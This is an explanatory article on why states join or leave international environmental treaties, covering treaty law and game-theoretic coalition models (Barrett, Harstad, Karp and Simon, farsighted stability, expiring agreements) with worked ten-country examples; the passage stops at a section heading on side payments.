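# Treaty participation: self-enforcing agreements, minimum participation thresholds and climate clubs

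## Why getting states to join a treaty is difficult

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law, and it binds only the states that consent to it. Researchers study why some governments join a treaty while others stay out or leave, and how its terms change those decisions. Their main tool is game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Most of their examples come from climate change and other environmental problems, but the reasoning applies to any treaty under which states accept a burden at home for a benefit that other states share.

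States are hard to bring into a treaty partly because no world government can make them join. A national government can tax every district to pay for a flood barrier, including districts that would rather let their neighbours pay. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad 2024) contrasts such districts with countries, which are sovereign and can choose whether to take part. An agreement between countries therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that states join and comply because doing so serves each of them, without an outside enforcer.

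### Public goods and free riding

A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet by the same amount whether it is emitted in Poland or Peru. A cut in emissions anywhere therefore helps every country, and nobody can exclude a country that didn't contribute. Economists call such a benefit a public good, or a global public good when it reaches the whole world.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that each of twenty countries could close a group of coal plants at a cost of $100 million, and that each country's closures would prevent $300 million in damage, with the benefit spread evenly across all twenty. A country that acted alone would pay $100 million and get back $15 million, so it keeps its plants open. If all twenty close their plants, each pays $100 million and gets back $300 million, a gain of $200 million. But a country that stays out while the other nineteen act gains $285 million, because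 it pays nothing and still benefits from their closures. Every country therefore has a reason to free ride, which means enjoying the benefits of others' restraint without sharing the cost.

In *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, the economist Scott Barrett compares such problems to the Prisoners' Dilemma, a game in which players who each pursue their own interest end up with a result that is bad for all of them. Many other international problems are easier to solve. When countries choose a common technical standard, for example, each wants to do what the others are doing, so nobody gains by breaking with the standard once they have settled on it. Game theorists call this a coordination game, and it needs negotiation but hardly any enforcement.

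A state can sometimes escape the dilemma by taking ownership of the resource. Iceland extended its claim over the surrounding fishery from three miles to four in 1930, and by stages to two hundred in 1975. As Barrett recounts, other states eventually recognized the claim, which let Iceland keep foreign boats out and manage the fish better. No state can take ownership of part of the atmosphere in this way, so treaties are the remaining option.

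### How a state becomes bound by a treaty

The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1980), the official British text of the 1969 treaty, sets out the general rules for making treaties. Negotiators first adopt a text, which at a conference normally takes the votes of two-thirds of the states present. Voting for the text does not commit a government to carrying out the treaty.

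States next sign the treaty, but for most large treaties signing does not amount to consent to be bound. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*, signature expresses a willingness to continue the treaty-making process. It also obliges the state to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, though under the Vienna Convention this duty ends once the state makes clear that it does not intend to join.

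A state consents to a treaty by ratifying it. The time between signature and ratification lets a government win approval at home and pass any laws it needs, according to the United Nations' treaty-drafting handbook, *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties* (2003). Ratification can stall during this time. Governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol, the first treaty with binding limits on greenhouse gas emissions, in December 1997. By January 2000, Barrett notes, it had 84 signatories but 22 parties.

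Even after a state ratifies a treaty, it is not bound by the treaty's obligations until the treaty enters into force, usually some time after a set number of states have ratified. Among the examples in the United Nations handbook, a 1956 convention on slavery needed two states and the statute of the International Criminal Court needed sixty. Kyoto needed 55 states, including industrialized countries that together produced at least 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. This kind of requirement is called a minimum participation threshold, and it can affect who joins as well as when the treaty starts. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *UN Climate Talks*, Kyoto entered into force in 2005 without the United States, then the leading emitter, whose government had pulled out in 2001, citing its economic interest.

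States can join a treaty late by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, defines accession as accepting the opportunity to join a treaty that other states have already negotiated and signed.

Many treaties also contain an exit clause. The 1997 convention banning anti-personnel landmines gives each member the right to withdraw "in exercising its national sovereignty", normally after six months' notice. The United States left the Paris Agreement, the 2015 successor to Kyoto, on 27 January 2026, and its exit from the wider United Nations climate convention is due in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026).

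A treaty without an exit clause is legally harder to leave. In 1997, North Korea announced that it was withdrawing from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a human rights treaty with no such clause. According to the United Nations handbook, the Secretary-General replied that North Korea could leave only if every other party agreed. North Korea therefore remained a party on paper, but the reply gave no one the means to make its government obey the treaty.

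Two further rules in the Vienna Convention protect states that never join. A treaty creates no obligations for an outsider without its consent, and a treaty obtained by the unlawful threat or use of force is void. The article on force does not mention economic pressure, which proposals to penalize outsiders rely on.

### Joining, complying, and how much a treaty requires

Participation means joining an agreement, and compliance means doing what it requires after joining. Depth is how much an agreement requires of its members beyond what they would do anyway. People who argue over whether a treaty "works" often have different ones of these in mind, and a treaty can do well on one and badly on another.

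Barrett, citing the legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, calls states' record of keeping their treaties exemplary. One explanation is that custom and reputation lead governments to comply, since a government that breaks one agreement will find it harder to enter the next. George Downs and colleagues, whom Barrett also cites, suggested instead that states may sign only treaties that require what they would have done anyway, or whose obligations are so weak that no state has a reason to break them. High compliance is consistent with both explanations, so it is not evidence for one over the other.

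Barrett thinks that both sides overlook participation. He argues that the worst thing a member can plausibly do is behave as if it had never joined, and that any smaller breach needs only a smaller punishment. On this argument, if the other members can credibly punish a country enough to stop it from staying out, they can also stop it from cheating.

Harstad thinks compliance can be harder to secure than participation. In the models he surveys, a country decides whether to join once, at the start and in public, but it decides whether to comply every day. A country that cheats can expect the others to keep their promises until they notice. Barrett's argument is strong where others detect a breach quickly, and weaker where a government can hide one long enough to profit from it.

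A treaty that every country joins can still fail by requiring too little. The more a treaty requires, the more each country saves by staying out, and the heavier the punishment needed to keep it in. Heavy punishments usually hurt the countries that impose them, so threats to use them are not believable. Negotiators who want every country to join can instead lower the requirement until all are content to sign. Barrett calls the result a consensus treaty. Every member still free rides by providing too little of the public good.

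The 1992 United Nations climate convention had 197 ratifications by 2019, but it contains no binding emissions cuts, no targets and no timetable, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The Paris Agreement goes further, but governments write their own pledges. National plans would deliver at most a third of the emissions cuts needed by 2035, according to United Nations findings reported in Eco-Business' *Countries' climate plans point to 2.6°C as 1.5°C limit set*.

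Full compliance with the Paris pledges for 2030 and 2035 would reduce projected warming only slightly. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) projects 2.7°C of warming by 2100 under current policies, and 2.6°C if every government met those targets. Keeping the longer-term promises as well would lower the projection to 2.1°C, which is above the 1.5°C goal. Paris may still have made a difference, because some current policies might not exist without it, but stricter enforcement of the near-term pledges would not be enough to reach 1.5°C.

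A shallow treaty, which requires little of each country, can do more good with many members than a demanding treaty with few if wide membership makes the whole effort cheaper, as Barrett expects for climate change. Harstad makes the related point that modest terms attract more members.

### The terms the models use

In game theory, a Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player would gain by changing only its own. Keeping all the coal plants open is a Nash equilibrium for the twenty countries, because any country that closed its plants alone would lose $85 million.

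A coalition is the set of countries that have joined an agreement. The grand coalition would contain every country in the world.

Whether the pact lasts depends on two conditions. Internal stability means that no member would gain by leaving. In the methane pact, Chile stays if leaving would save it less than it would lose from weaker cuts by Norway and Japan. Those two would relax their cuts because they would no longer take harm to Chile into account. External stability means that no outsider would gain by joining. Peru stays out if its new obligations would cost it more than it would gain from the extra cuts the other three would make if it joined. A coalition that meets both conditions is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which each country decides whether to join. The basic model predicts that such coalitions are very small, with at most three members in a common version that Harstad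 describes.

Leakage occurs when a restricted activity moves to, or grows in, countries outside the agreement, as when a steelmaker shuts a furnace in a member country and opens one in a non-member country. It makes free riding worse because outsiders gain industry as well as a cleaner atmosphere, while members' sacrifices achieve less. Barrett points out that, ironically, leakage also makes threats to restrict trade with outsiders more believable, because members who fear losing their industry have their own reason to impose such restrictions.

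### Where the evidence comes from

Harstad relies on mathematical models because he counts only two global climate agreements, Kyoto and Paris, which are too few to learn much from directly. A model includes only one or a few mechanisms, which makes it inaccurate but easy to reason about. It can show exactly what follows from a set of assumptions, for example that countries with certain costs will not hold a large coalition together. It does not establish whether real governments have those costs or think as the model assumes.

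In simulations fitted to data, researchers replace the identical countries of the simplest models with estimates of each country's emissions, trade and exposure to climate damage. They can then calculate, for example, how large a tariff on non-members would have to be to make a country better off joining than staying out. The results are only as reliable as the estimates, and those of climate damage are much disputed.

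In laboratory experiments, volunteers play the joining game for money. The experimenter can change one rule and keep everything else fixed, so the cause of any change in behaviour is fairly clear. Experiments can also test theorists' assumptions about how people play. Harstad cites studies in which subjects in complicated games played over time often chose the simple strategies that he assumes in his models. But unlike states, the volunteers play for small sums and have no voters, armies or industry lobbyists.

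Treaty records cover decisions with real stakes, and they offer many cases if researchers look beyond climate. Barrett put the number of multilateral environmental agreements at close to 200 at the end of the 1990s. But states choose which treaties to join, and negotiators write the terms with likely members in mind. A researcher who wants to know what a treaty changed has to estimate what its members would have done without it, which nobody has observed.

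## The basic model and its prediction of three members

The basic model of treaty participation is a two-stage game. Each country first decides whether to join an agreement. The members then choose the emissions cuts that maximize their combined payoff, while each outsider does what is best for itself. Countries know how everyone will behave afterwards when they decide whether to join. The model assumes that members do what they have agreed, so it covers participation but not compliance.

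*The case of two self-enforcing international agreements for environmental protection* (Osmani and Tol, 2006) lists the simplifications behind a well-known version of the basic model. All countries are identical, and each knows the others' costs and benefits. Every country can see immediately how much the others cut their pollution, and pollution does not build up over time. No real negotiation meets these conditions, but assuming them leaves free riding as almost the only obstacle to cooperation, so theorists can calculate how much harm it does by itself.

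### A model borrowed from cartels

Economists first built this kind of game to study firms that fix prices. *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983) models an industry in which some firms form a cartel and hold back output to raise the price. The other firms take that price as given and sell as much as they profitably can. Every firm gains from the cartel, but the outsiders gain more because they sell more at the same price. In 1950, George Stigler had noticed the same problem with mergers. The paper quotes his remark that the promoter of a merger could expect from each firm "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation".

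Stigler concluded that cartels would be unstable. d'Aspremont and colleagues replied that he had overlooked what happens to the price when a firm leaves. The smaller cartel restricts output less, so the price falls, and the firm that left must also sell at the lower price. If the price falls far enough, the firm does better by staying. To make this precise, they defined internal and external stability, the two conditions that treaty researchers still use.

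They also proved that an industry with a finite number of identical firms always has at least one stable cartel. The proof starts with a cartel of one firm, which has no reason to leave, and adds outsiders one at a time until no outsider would gain by joining or no outsiders remain. The cartel is internally stable at every step, because a firm that gained by joining would lose by leaving. The result fails with infinitely many tiny firms, because one firm's departure no longer changes the price.

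The proof doesn't determine the size of the stable cartel. In the one worked example, which uses simple formulas for demand and cost, the cartel has exactly three members whenever the industry has at least four firms.

In the treaty version, members cut emissions instead of withholding output, and outsiders enjoy a cleaner atmosphere instead of a higher price. Michael Hoel in 1992, Carlo Carraro and Domenico Siniscalco in 1993, and Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, were among the first to apply the model to treaties. Kolstad (2003), in *Uncertainty in Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, sums up their findings that an agreement is unlikely to have many members and that, if it does, the gains from cooperating must be low.

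### Deriving the limit of three

Harstad gives a short version of the derivation that needs only school algebra. Let y be the emissions that a country would choose if it ignored the climate, and let g be the emissions that it actually chooses. Cutting back costs the country (b/2)(y − g)², so each further tonne costs more to cut than the one before, and a larger b makes all cuts more expensive. Each tonne emitted anywhere in the world does harm worth c to every country. A country's payoff is therefore

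−(b/2)(y − g)² − c × (world emissions).

A country acting alone cuts until the next tonne would cost it more than c, the harm which that tonne does to the country itself. It ends up emitting y − c/b. A coalition of m countries counts the harm to all its members, so it cuts until the next tonne costs mc, and each member emits y − mc/b. The difference between these two levels is what a member contributes because of the agreement:

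x = (m − 1)c/b.

This x is the depth of the agreement, as the previous section defined it. Outsiders contribute nothing beyond what they would have done anyway.

Now compare a country's payoff with what it would get if there were no agreement at all. It gains c for every tonne that other countries contribute, and its own contribution costs it (b/2)x². (That figure is already net of the benefit that the country gets from its own cuts.)

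A member of a coalition of m countries has m − 1 partners, each contributing (m − 1)c/b. Their cuts are worth (m − 1)² × c²/b to it, and its own contribution costs half as much. Staying in therefore pays

(m − 1)²/2 × c²/b.

If the member leaves, the m − 1 countries still in the coalition stop counting the harm to it, and each lowers its contribution to (m − 2)c/b. The leaver contributes nothing and still benefits from theirs. Leaving therefore pays

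(m − 1)(m − 2) × c²/b.

The member stays if (m − 1)²/2 is at least (m − 1)(m − 2). Dividing both sides by m − 1 gives (m − 1)/2 ≥ m − 2, which holds only when m ≤ 3.

In a coalition of exactly three, a member does equally well by staying or leaving. Harstad therefore also counts a coalition of two as stable, because a third country would gain nothing by joining. Having no agreement is also stable, because a country that joins alone has no partners and behaves as before. Theorists who want a single answer usually assume that a country joins when it would do equally well either way, which gives a coalition of three.

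Both b and c have dropped out of the condition. If climate damage doubles, members cut twice as much and each tonne cut is worth twice as much, so the payoffs from staying and from leaving both rise fourfold. If cutting emissions becomes twice as expensive, both payoffs halve. Neither change affects which payoff is larger, so in this model neither worse damage nor cheaper clean energy adds a member. The number of countries in the world doesn't appear in the condition either, so the limit is three whether there are ten countries or two hundred.

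### Ten identical countries

Suppose the world has ten such countries. The table gives contributions in units of c/b and payoffs in units of c²/b, counted from zero when there is no agreement.

| Members | Each member contributes | Each member gets | A member would get by leaving | Each outsider gets | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | – | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 17 |
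| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 48 |
| 4 | 3 | 4.5 | 6 | 12 | 90 |
| 5 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 20 | 140 |
| 7 | 6 | 18 | 30 | 42 | 252 |
| 10 | 9 | 40.5 | 72 | – | 405 |

With three members, each member gets 2, each of the seven outsiders gets 6, and the world total is 48. If all ten joined, each would get 40.5 and the total would be 405. The stable three-member agreement therefore delivers about 12 percent of the total under full cooperation.

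A coalition of four fails because a member gets 4.5 by staying and 6 by leaving. A member that leaves saves 4.5, the cost of its own contribution, but loses 3 because each of its three former partners then contributes 2 instead of 3.

The gap between the two numbers widens in larger coalitions. A country that leaves the grand coalition saves 40.5 but loses only 9, because its nine former partners each cut back by one unit. Each remaining member would cut back by the same amount in a coalition of any size, so the loss from leaving grows in proportion to the number of partners, while the saving grows with the square of that number.

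The remaining members do punish a country that leaves, in a sense, but only as much as suits them. FAO, the United Nations food and agriculture agency, explains in an account of Barrett's early work that the punishment is believable because members always do what is best for the group that is left. The punishment is so weak for the same reason. FAO's account also works through an example of ten countries with particular values for costs and benefits, and its figures match the table once converted. Without an agreement, the ten countries cut pollution by a total of 400 units. An agreement with three members raises this to 640, and full cooperation would raise it to 4,000.

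The shortfall grows with the number of countries, because the coalition stays at three while the possible gains increase. With a hundred countries of the same kind, three members would deliver about 0.1 percent of the gains from full cooperation.

The model predicts how many countries join but not which ones. Every country would rather be one of the seven outsiders getting 6 than one of the three members getting 2, and if all ten wait for others to join, no agreement forms. FAO acknowledges that it isn't obvious how identical countries would reach the predicted outcome. It suggests that this is less of a problem when countries differ, because those with the most to gain have the clearest reason to join first.

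The prediction also depends heavily on the assumption that the other members keep the agreement going after one leaves. Kolstad describes a rival assumption, from Parkash Chander and Henry Tulkens, under which one departure dissolves the whole agreement. Each of the ten countries would then get 40.5 by staying and nothing by leaving, so all of them would stay. But Kolstad doubts that the threat is credible, and the example supports this doubt. If one country did leave, the other nine would get 32 each by continuing and nothing by disbanding. Models of farsighted stability, in which a country predicts which others would actually follow it out, lie between the two assumptions.

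### When the members move first

In the model so far, each tonne emitted does the same harm however much the world emits, so an outsider's best level of emissions does not depend on what the coalition does. In Barrett's best-known model, each further unit of pollution control is worth less than the one before, so outsiders do less when members do more. The members also choose first, knowing how the outsiders will react, which makes the coalition what economists call a Stackelberg leader.

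The limit of three members then disappears. *Self-enforcing international environmental agreements revisited* (Rubio and Ulph, 2006) summarizes the result that a stable agreement can have any number of members from two up to every country, depending on costs and benefits. But it attracts many members only when full cooperation would achieve little more than no cooperation.

Osmani and Tol calculated an example in which five of ten countries form a stable coalition. The ten countries would earn a total of 7,255 in the model's units without an agreement and 7,377 with full cooperation. Full cooperation would thus raise their total payoff by less than 2 percent, and the five-member agreement achieves only about a fifth of that gain. Each member earns 725.8, compared with 725.5 without an agreement, while each outsider earns 730.0.

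Moving first can lead members to cut less. In a coalition of two, each member cuts 3.3 units instead of the 8.6 it would cut without an agreement. The members know that outsiders will make up part of the difference, so they free ride, and total cuts fall from 85.7 to 83.9. A coalition of five has fewer outsiders to rely on, and its members cut 9.7 each.

The same behaviour helps to keep the five together. If one member left, the remaining four would lower their cuts from 9.7 to 7.8. The leaver would earn 723.2, less than it earns as a member, so it stays. Leadership increases the loss from leaving because a smaller coalition relies more on cuts by outsiders, which would now include the leaver.

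Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis (2006), in *Stable International Environmental Agreements*, found that in this kind of model a member's welfare is almost at its lowest when the agreement is stable. The five-member example fits this finding, since members earn least in a coalition of four and only slightly more at the stable size of five.

### Playing the game every year

Countries deal with each other year after year, which ought to make free riding riskier. Suppose the ten countries from the table all cooperate, and agree that if any of them stops contributing, the agreement ends for good. A country that stops gets 81 instead of 40.5 in the first year, because the other nine are still making their full contributions. After that it gets nothing, instead of 40.5 every year. A country therefore gains nothing by stopping if it gives next year's payoff at least half as much weight as this year's.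 On this reasoning, a self-enforcing agreement could include every country.

If the agreement ended, each of the ten countries would lose 40.5 a year, so all of them would gain by meeting again and restarting it. A government that expects this has little reason to fear the threat to end the agreement.

Barrett therefore studied a second model, in which countries play an endlessly repeated game but can use only renegotiation-proof punishments. These are punishments that the countries would not all prefer to call off when the time came to carry them out. He found that when many countries share the resource, agreements can still do little to improve on what the countries would achieve without cooperating.

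### The paradox of international agreements

Real treaties often have far more than three members. About 150 countries signed each of the 1992 conventions on climate change and biological diversity, according to FAO. Harstad reports that researchers call this mismatch between prediction and practice the "paradox of international agreements", a phrase he takes from a 2005 handbook chapter by the economists Charles Kolstad and Michael Toman.

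In the chapter itself, Kolstad and Toman use the phrase slightly differently, for the finding that agreement is hardest to reach where it would do a lot of good. The more the world gains from cooperation, compared with what a country can achieve alone, the stronger that country's reason to free ride. Self-enforcing agreements are easiest to reach when little is at stake, when a few countries cause most of the problem, or when the danger is so grave that every country would take strong action even without one. Kolstad and Toman place climate change in the difficult range between these cases, where the total risk may be large but most of the benefit to any one country comes from what others do.

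The second meaning suggests one explanation for the first, which is that many large treaties may be shallow, as the 1992 climate convention is. But the basic model cannot produce a shallow treaty. It assumes that members always choose the cuts that are best for them as a group, so a coalition of 150 countries would set very demanding terms and then break up. The prediction of three members applies only to agreements that require these cuts, and doesn't rule out broad agreements with modest terms.

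### How far the result depends on the formulas

The number three comes from particular formulas for costs and benefits, and theorists have tried many others. FAO reproduces Barrett's results for four of them. The formula behind the ten-country table gives three members. Another, in which the cost of further cuts rises along a different curve, gives two. A version in which every unit costs the same to cut, while the benefits of further cuts decline, gives none. The fourth, which Barrett used for his first-mover model, gives anywhere from no members to every country. The only conclusion FAO regards as robust is that an agreement can do little to raise the world's welfare when the number of countries is large.

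Theorists have also argued about Barrett's large coalitions, which he found by numerical simulation. Rubio and Ulph point out that his model let emissions fall below zero, so a country could cut more than it emitted. Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis solved the first-mover model with algebra and found that if there are more than four countries, exactly one size of agreement is stable, and it has two, three or four members.

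That result assumes that every country continues to emit. *Climate coalitions cannot avert the crisis only by moving first*, a later paper by Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Stefania Strantza, notes that Rubio and Ulph found larger stable coalitions once emissions reach zero. Large coalitions are therefore possible without negative emissions, but only where the lower limit of zero constrains emissions.

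Diamantoudi and colleagues then treated how much a country emits and how much it spends on cleaning up as separate decisions, which earlier models had merged. When cleaning up is cheap, large coalitions can form, even one that includes every country, but they add very little because each country would do nearly the same cleaning up by itself. When cleaning up is expensive, large coalitions form only if the damage from emissions is high relative to the benefits of emitting, and they need net emissions below zero, which the paper treats as impossible. This supports Barrett's pessimism by another route, at least as long as moving first is the coalition's only advantage.

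Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements*, raised a more fundamental challenge by asking what can be proved without choosing a formula. One of their opening examples, taken from Barrett's later work, shows how easily the predicted number of members can change. In it, each unit of cuts costs the same up to a fixed limit, and no country would make any cuts alone.

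The twenty countries with coal plants in the previous section are in this position. Closing a country's plants costs it $100 million and is worth $15 million to each of the twenty. An agreement among seven countries can last, because each pays $100 million and gets $105 million in benefits. If one leaves, the other six would each get only $90 million from closing their plants, so they keep them open and the country that left gets nothing. An eighth member could leave without causing this, because the other seven would still close their plants.

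Lower costs reduce the total gain in this example. If closing the plants cost only $40 million, three countries would be enough to make it worthwhile, and the stable coalition would shrink from seven to three. The total gain to all twenty countries would fall from $1.4 billion to $780 million, even though the gain available from full cooperation would rise.

Karp and Simon proved that, for countries that would make at least some cuts alone, the limit of three members holds more generally than earlier work had shown. It applies whenever each unit of cuts brings the same benefit and the cost of a further unit rises at a steady or increasing rate as cuts deepen.

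They explain the result by splitting a country's decision to join into two steps. The newcomer first raises its cuts to match those of the existing members, which leaves it worse off. All members then raise their cuts further because the coalition is larger, which leaves the newcomer better off. In the ten-country example, the gain from the second step is always 0.5. The loss from the first step is zero for the second country to join, 0.5 for the third and 2 for the fourth, so a fourth never joins.

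A larger coalition therefore needs a bigger collective response to each newcomer. Karp and Simon showed that this happens when the cost of further cuts starts to rise more slowly. They consider this realistic, because a country usually has more than one way to cut emissions and can switch to another when the first becomes expensive. When they dropped the condition on how costs rise, they found that a stable agreement could be any size, and that for some cost curves it captured all the gains from cooperation.

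Suppose that a technology in the ten-country world keeps the cost of a further unit, net of the country's own benefit, from rising above 3.5, and that each country can contribute at most 20 units. With four members, a unit from one member is worth 3 in total to the other three, so they don't use the technology and contribute 3 units each, as before. With five members, a unit is worth 4 to the other members, more than the maximum net cost of 3.5, so every member contributes the full 20. Each then gets about 16. If one left, the other four would each return to contributing 3 units and it would get only 12, so all five stay. The total for the ten countries is about 581, half of what full cooperation would bring with the same technology.

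But a coalition of three is stable here too. A fourth country would lose by joining, so two countries would have to join at once to bring the membership from three to five. The result also depends on where costs level off. If a better version of the technology held the cost at 2.5 instead of 3.5, four members would be enough to make it worth using, and a fifth country could stay out without stopping them. The stable coalition would then have four members, and the total would drop to about 533.

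Karp and Simon conclude that the theory gives less reason for pessimism than most researchers had thought, and they challenge the advice that a treaty can succeed only if it includes some way to punish outsiders. They prove that no general law limits deep agreements to three countries, but they don't show that real governments' costs level off where they would need to for a larger agreement. Someone would have to measure those costs to find out.

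## Changes to the model that allow larger coalitions

Karp and Simon got a larger coalition by changing how the cost of cuts rises. Other theorists have kept costs and benefits like those in the ten-country example and changed other parts of the model. Several of them change the assumption that when one country leaves an agreement, all the others stay.

### Countries that foresee who would follow them

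In the basic model, a country considering whether to leave a coalition of five expects the other four to stay. But a coalition of four is unstable, so a country that looked further ahead would expect a second country to leave too, reducing the coalition to three. The first country would then get 6 as an outsider, compared with 8 if it stayed in the coalition of five, so it would stay.

A coalition that holds together for this reason has farsighted stability. To find which sizes have it, let s be the largest stable size below m. If one country leaves a coalition of m, others follow until s members remain, and the country that left gets s(s − 1), in the same units of c²/b as before. It stays if

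(m − 1)²/2 ≥ s(s − 1).

Three is stable, as in the basic model, and the other sizes follow one at a time.

| Members | A member gets | If one leaves, the coalition shrinks to | The leaver gets | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| 4 | 4.5 | 3 | 6 | No |
| 5 | 8 | 3 | 6 | Yes |
| 6 | 12.5 | 5 | 20 | No |
| 7 | 18 | 5 | 20 | No |
| 8 | 24.5 | 5 | 20 | Yes |
| 9 | 32 | 8 | 56 | No |
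| 10 | 40.5 | 8 | 56 | No |
| 11 | 50 | 8 | 56 | No |
| 12 | 60.5 | 8 | 56 | Yes |

With ten countries, the largest stable coalition has eight members. The total for all ten countries is then 308, about 76 percent of what full cooperation would bring, compared with 12 percent for a coalition of three. A coalition of all ten still fails, because a country that left would expect only one other to follow it and could then benefit from the cuts of the remaining eight. If there were eight or twelve such countries, all of them could join.

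The eight stay together only because each believes that two more would leave after it. If one did leave, each of the remaining seven would want to be one of the next two to leave, because those two would get 20 each and the other five only 8 each. The calculation also assumes a country that leaves can't rejoin. If the first country to leave could rejoin after seeing that nobody followed, leaving would be much less risky.

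Parkash Chander and Henry Tulkens, whose assumption that one departure dissolves the whole agreement came up earlier, work in cooperative game theory. It studies which groups could do better by breaking away and how the members of an agreement should share its gains. They assume that a group that breaks away expects every other country to act alone. In the ten-country example, even nine countries that broke away together would get only 32 each instead of 40.5, so no group has a reason to leave.

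A country that left the grand coalition of ten would get a payoff of 72 if the other nine stayed, as the basic model assumes. It would get 56 if one more country also left, as a farsighted country expects, and nothing if the agreement collapsed.

### Several agreements side by side

Harstad gives the farsighted sizes as 3, 5, 8, 13 and 20, while the table has 12 instead of 13. He takes his numbers from *Coalitional Power and Public Goods* (Ray and Vohra, 2001), which studies a different game. In that game, countries propose agreements one after another. Once a group accepts a proposal, its membership is final, and the countries outside it can form their own groups.

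With twelve countries in this game, a country that stays out expects the other eleven to split into groups of eight and three. The eight provide it with 56, as in the table, and the three contribute 2 units each, adding 6. Its total of 62 is more than the 60.5 it would get in an agreement of all twelve, so that agreement doesn't form. In the table, countries outside the eight are assumed to contribute nothing extra, so a country that leaves gets only 56 and the agreement of twelve is stable. With thirteen countries, the best alternative to a full agreement is for five to form their own group and leave the other eight to cooperate. Each of the five would get 64, less than the 72 from a full agreement, so all thirteen join.

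In Ray and Vohra's game, ten countries split into a group of two and a group of eight. The two commit first, knowing that the other eight will then do best by cooperating fully with one another. Each of the two gets a payoff of 56.5 and each of the eight gets 26.5, for a total of 325. Ray and Vohra prove that whenever the grand coalition fails to form, the largest group still contains more than half of all countries.

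This is far more hopeful than a limit of three, but it assumes that groups never change their membership. Ray and Vohra acknowledge that the assumption matters and that it is unclear how to drop it. Once the pair had committed to staying apart, the other eight countries would gain by paying them to join. But every country would then want to be one of the two, and the eight couldn't pay everyone to give up that position.

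Even short-sighted countries can do better with several agreements than with one. Harstad considers it unreasonable that the basic model allows only one. If the ten countries form three groups of three, each member gets 14, the remaining country gets 18, and the total is 144, three times what a single group of three achieves. Each group is as stable as a single group would be, because in this model a country's best level of cuts doesn't depend on what other groups do. Harstad reports a similar 2006 finding by Geir Asheim and colleagues that two agreements can leave countries better off than a single global treaty.

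The improvement shrinks as the number of countries grows. With a hundred countries, thirty-three groups of three would achieve about 4 percent of the possible gains. A VoxEU column on later work by Osmani and Tol describes the same pattern in Barrett's first-mover model, where a second agreement makes a noticeable difference only when there are few countries. The column suggests negotiating with only the twenty or so largest emitters, because emissions would still fall even if those talks split into two or three rival treaties.

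### Agreements that expire

Many agreements run for a fixed time and then come up for renewal. Battaglini and Harstad (2016), in *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements*, found that this can make large coalitions possible if the agreement limits emissions but leaves each country to decide how much to invest in clean technology.

A country that has built a lot of clean energy can cut its emissions cheaply, so the others will ask it to cut more when negotiations reopen. A country that expects this invests little as the renewal date approaches, which economists call a hold-up problem. This makes short agreements costly, so members would normally sign a long one.

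In Battaglini and Harstad's model, members choose the length of the agreement after they see who has joined. If an expected member stays out, they can sign a long agreement without it, or sign for one period and hope that it joins next time. Under the short agreement, they invest only as much as they would with no agreement. Emissions are then higher in the following period, which also hurts the country that stayed out. That country therefore gains less from free riding than it would in the basic model, and may prefer to join at once.

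The threat works only if the remaining members would carry it out. Harstad, in *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*, his lecture notes on the model, gives two upper limits on the number of members m. Let δ be the weight that a country gives to its payoff in the next period compared with this one, and let x be the cost of clean technology relative to the cost of using less energy. The members will wait for a missing country only if

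m ≤ 1 + 1/(1 − √((x + δ)/(x + 1))).

In a larger coalition, one missing country matters too little to be worth a period of low investment. The second limit comes from the country that is tempted to stay out. When x is greater than δ, it joins only if

m ≤ 3 + 2δ/(x − δ).

If clean technology is expensive, countries rely mainly on using less energy, so a drop in investment is a weak punishment. When x is no greater than δ, the second limit disappears.

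Suppose δ is 0.8. If x is 1, the first limit is 20 and the second is 11, so all ten countries can join. If x rises to 1.5, the second limit allows only five. If δ is below about 0.62, no value of x allows all ten to join.

A coalition of two or three is still an equilibrium in this model, so a large one forms only if countries expect it to. The large coalition disappears if the treaty sets investment levels as well as emissions, because a short agreement would then do no harm. It also disappears if negotiators fix the treaty's length before countries decide whether to join, as Kyoto's negotiators did when they wrote the dates of its first commitment period into the 1997 text.

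Kováč and Schmidt (2019), in *A simple dynamic climate cooperation model*, argue that the prospect of delay is enough to keep countries in a large coalition. Suppose all ten countries in the example expect to sign a permanent agreement, but one stays out. The other nine could sign without it and get 32 each in every period. If they wait and try again, they each get nothing now and 40.5 in every later period. They prefer to wait if δ is at least about 0.79. The country that stayed out then also gets nothing this period, when it could have had 40.5 by signing, so it has no reason to stay out.

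This reasoning fails if the nine can sign a temporary agreement while they wait. They would then get 32 each, and the absent country would get 72. Battaglini and Harstad allow such temporary agreements, so they also need the hold-up problem. Kováč and Schmidt also consider short-term agreements, which they model slightly differently, and they accept that the results of both papers are sensitive to such details. They suggest that real negotiations may be just as sensitive, and that this may help explain why the Copenhagen climate summit failed and the Paris talks succeeded.

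Eichner and Kollenbach's reply, *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements*, which has the same main title as the original paper, adds a second kind of clean technology that countries can build within a single period. A country can still install it before the current agreement ends, so the approach of new negotiations doesn't discourage investment in it. If it is cheap enough compared with the slower technology, the threat of low investment is no longer effective, and coalitions are again limited to three countries.

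They treat a period as five or ten years. According to the figures they cite, large dams take five to ten years to build and offshore wind farms take four to thirteen, while solar and onshore wind take less than two. In 2019, solar cost $57 per megawatt-hour and onshore wind $50, compared with $89 for offshore wind. Whether solar and onshore wind are cheap enough to remove the threat depends on how much each technology costs compared with saving energy. But as countries rely more on solar panels and less on slow projects, Battaglini and Harstad's mechanism becomes a weaker reason to expect a large coalition.

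### Unequal countries and side payments

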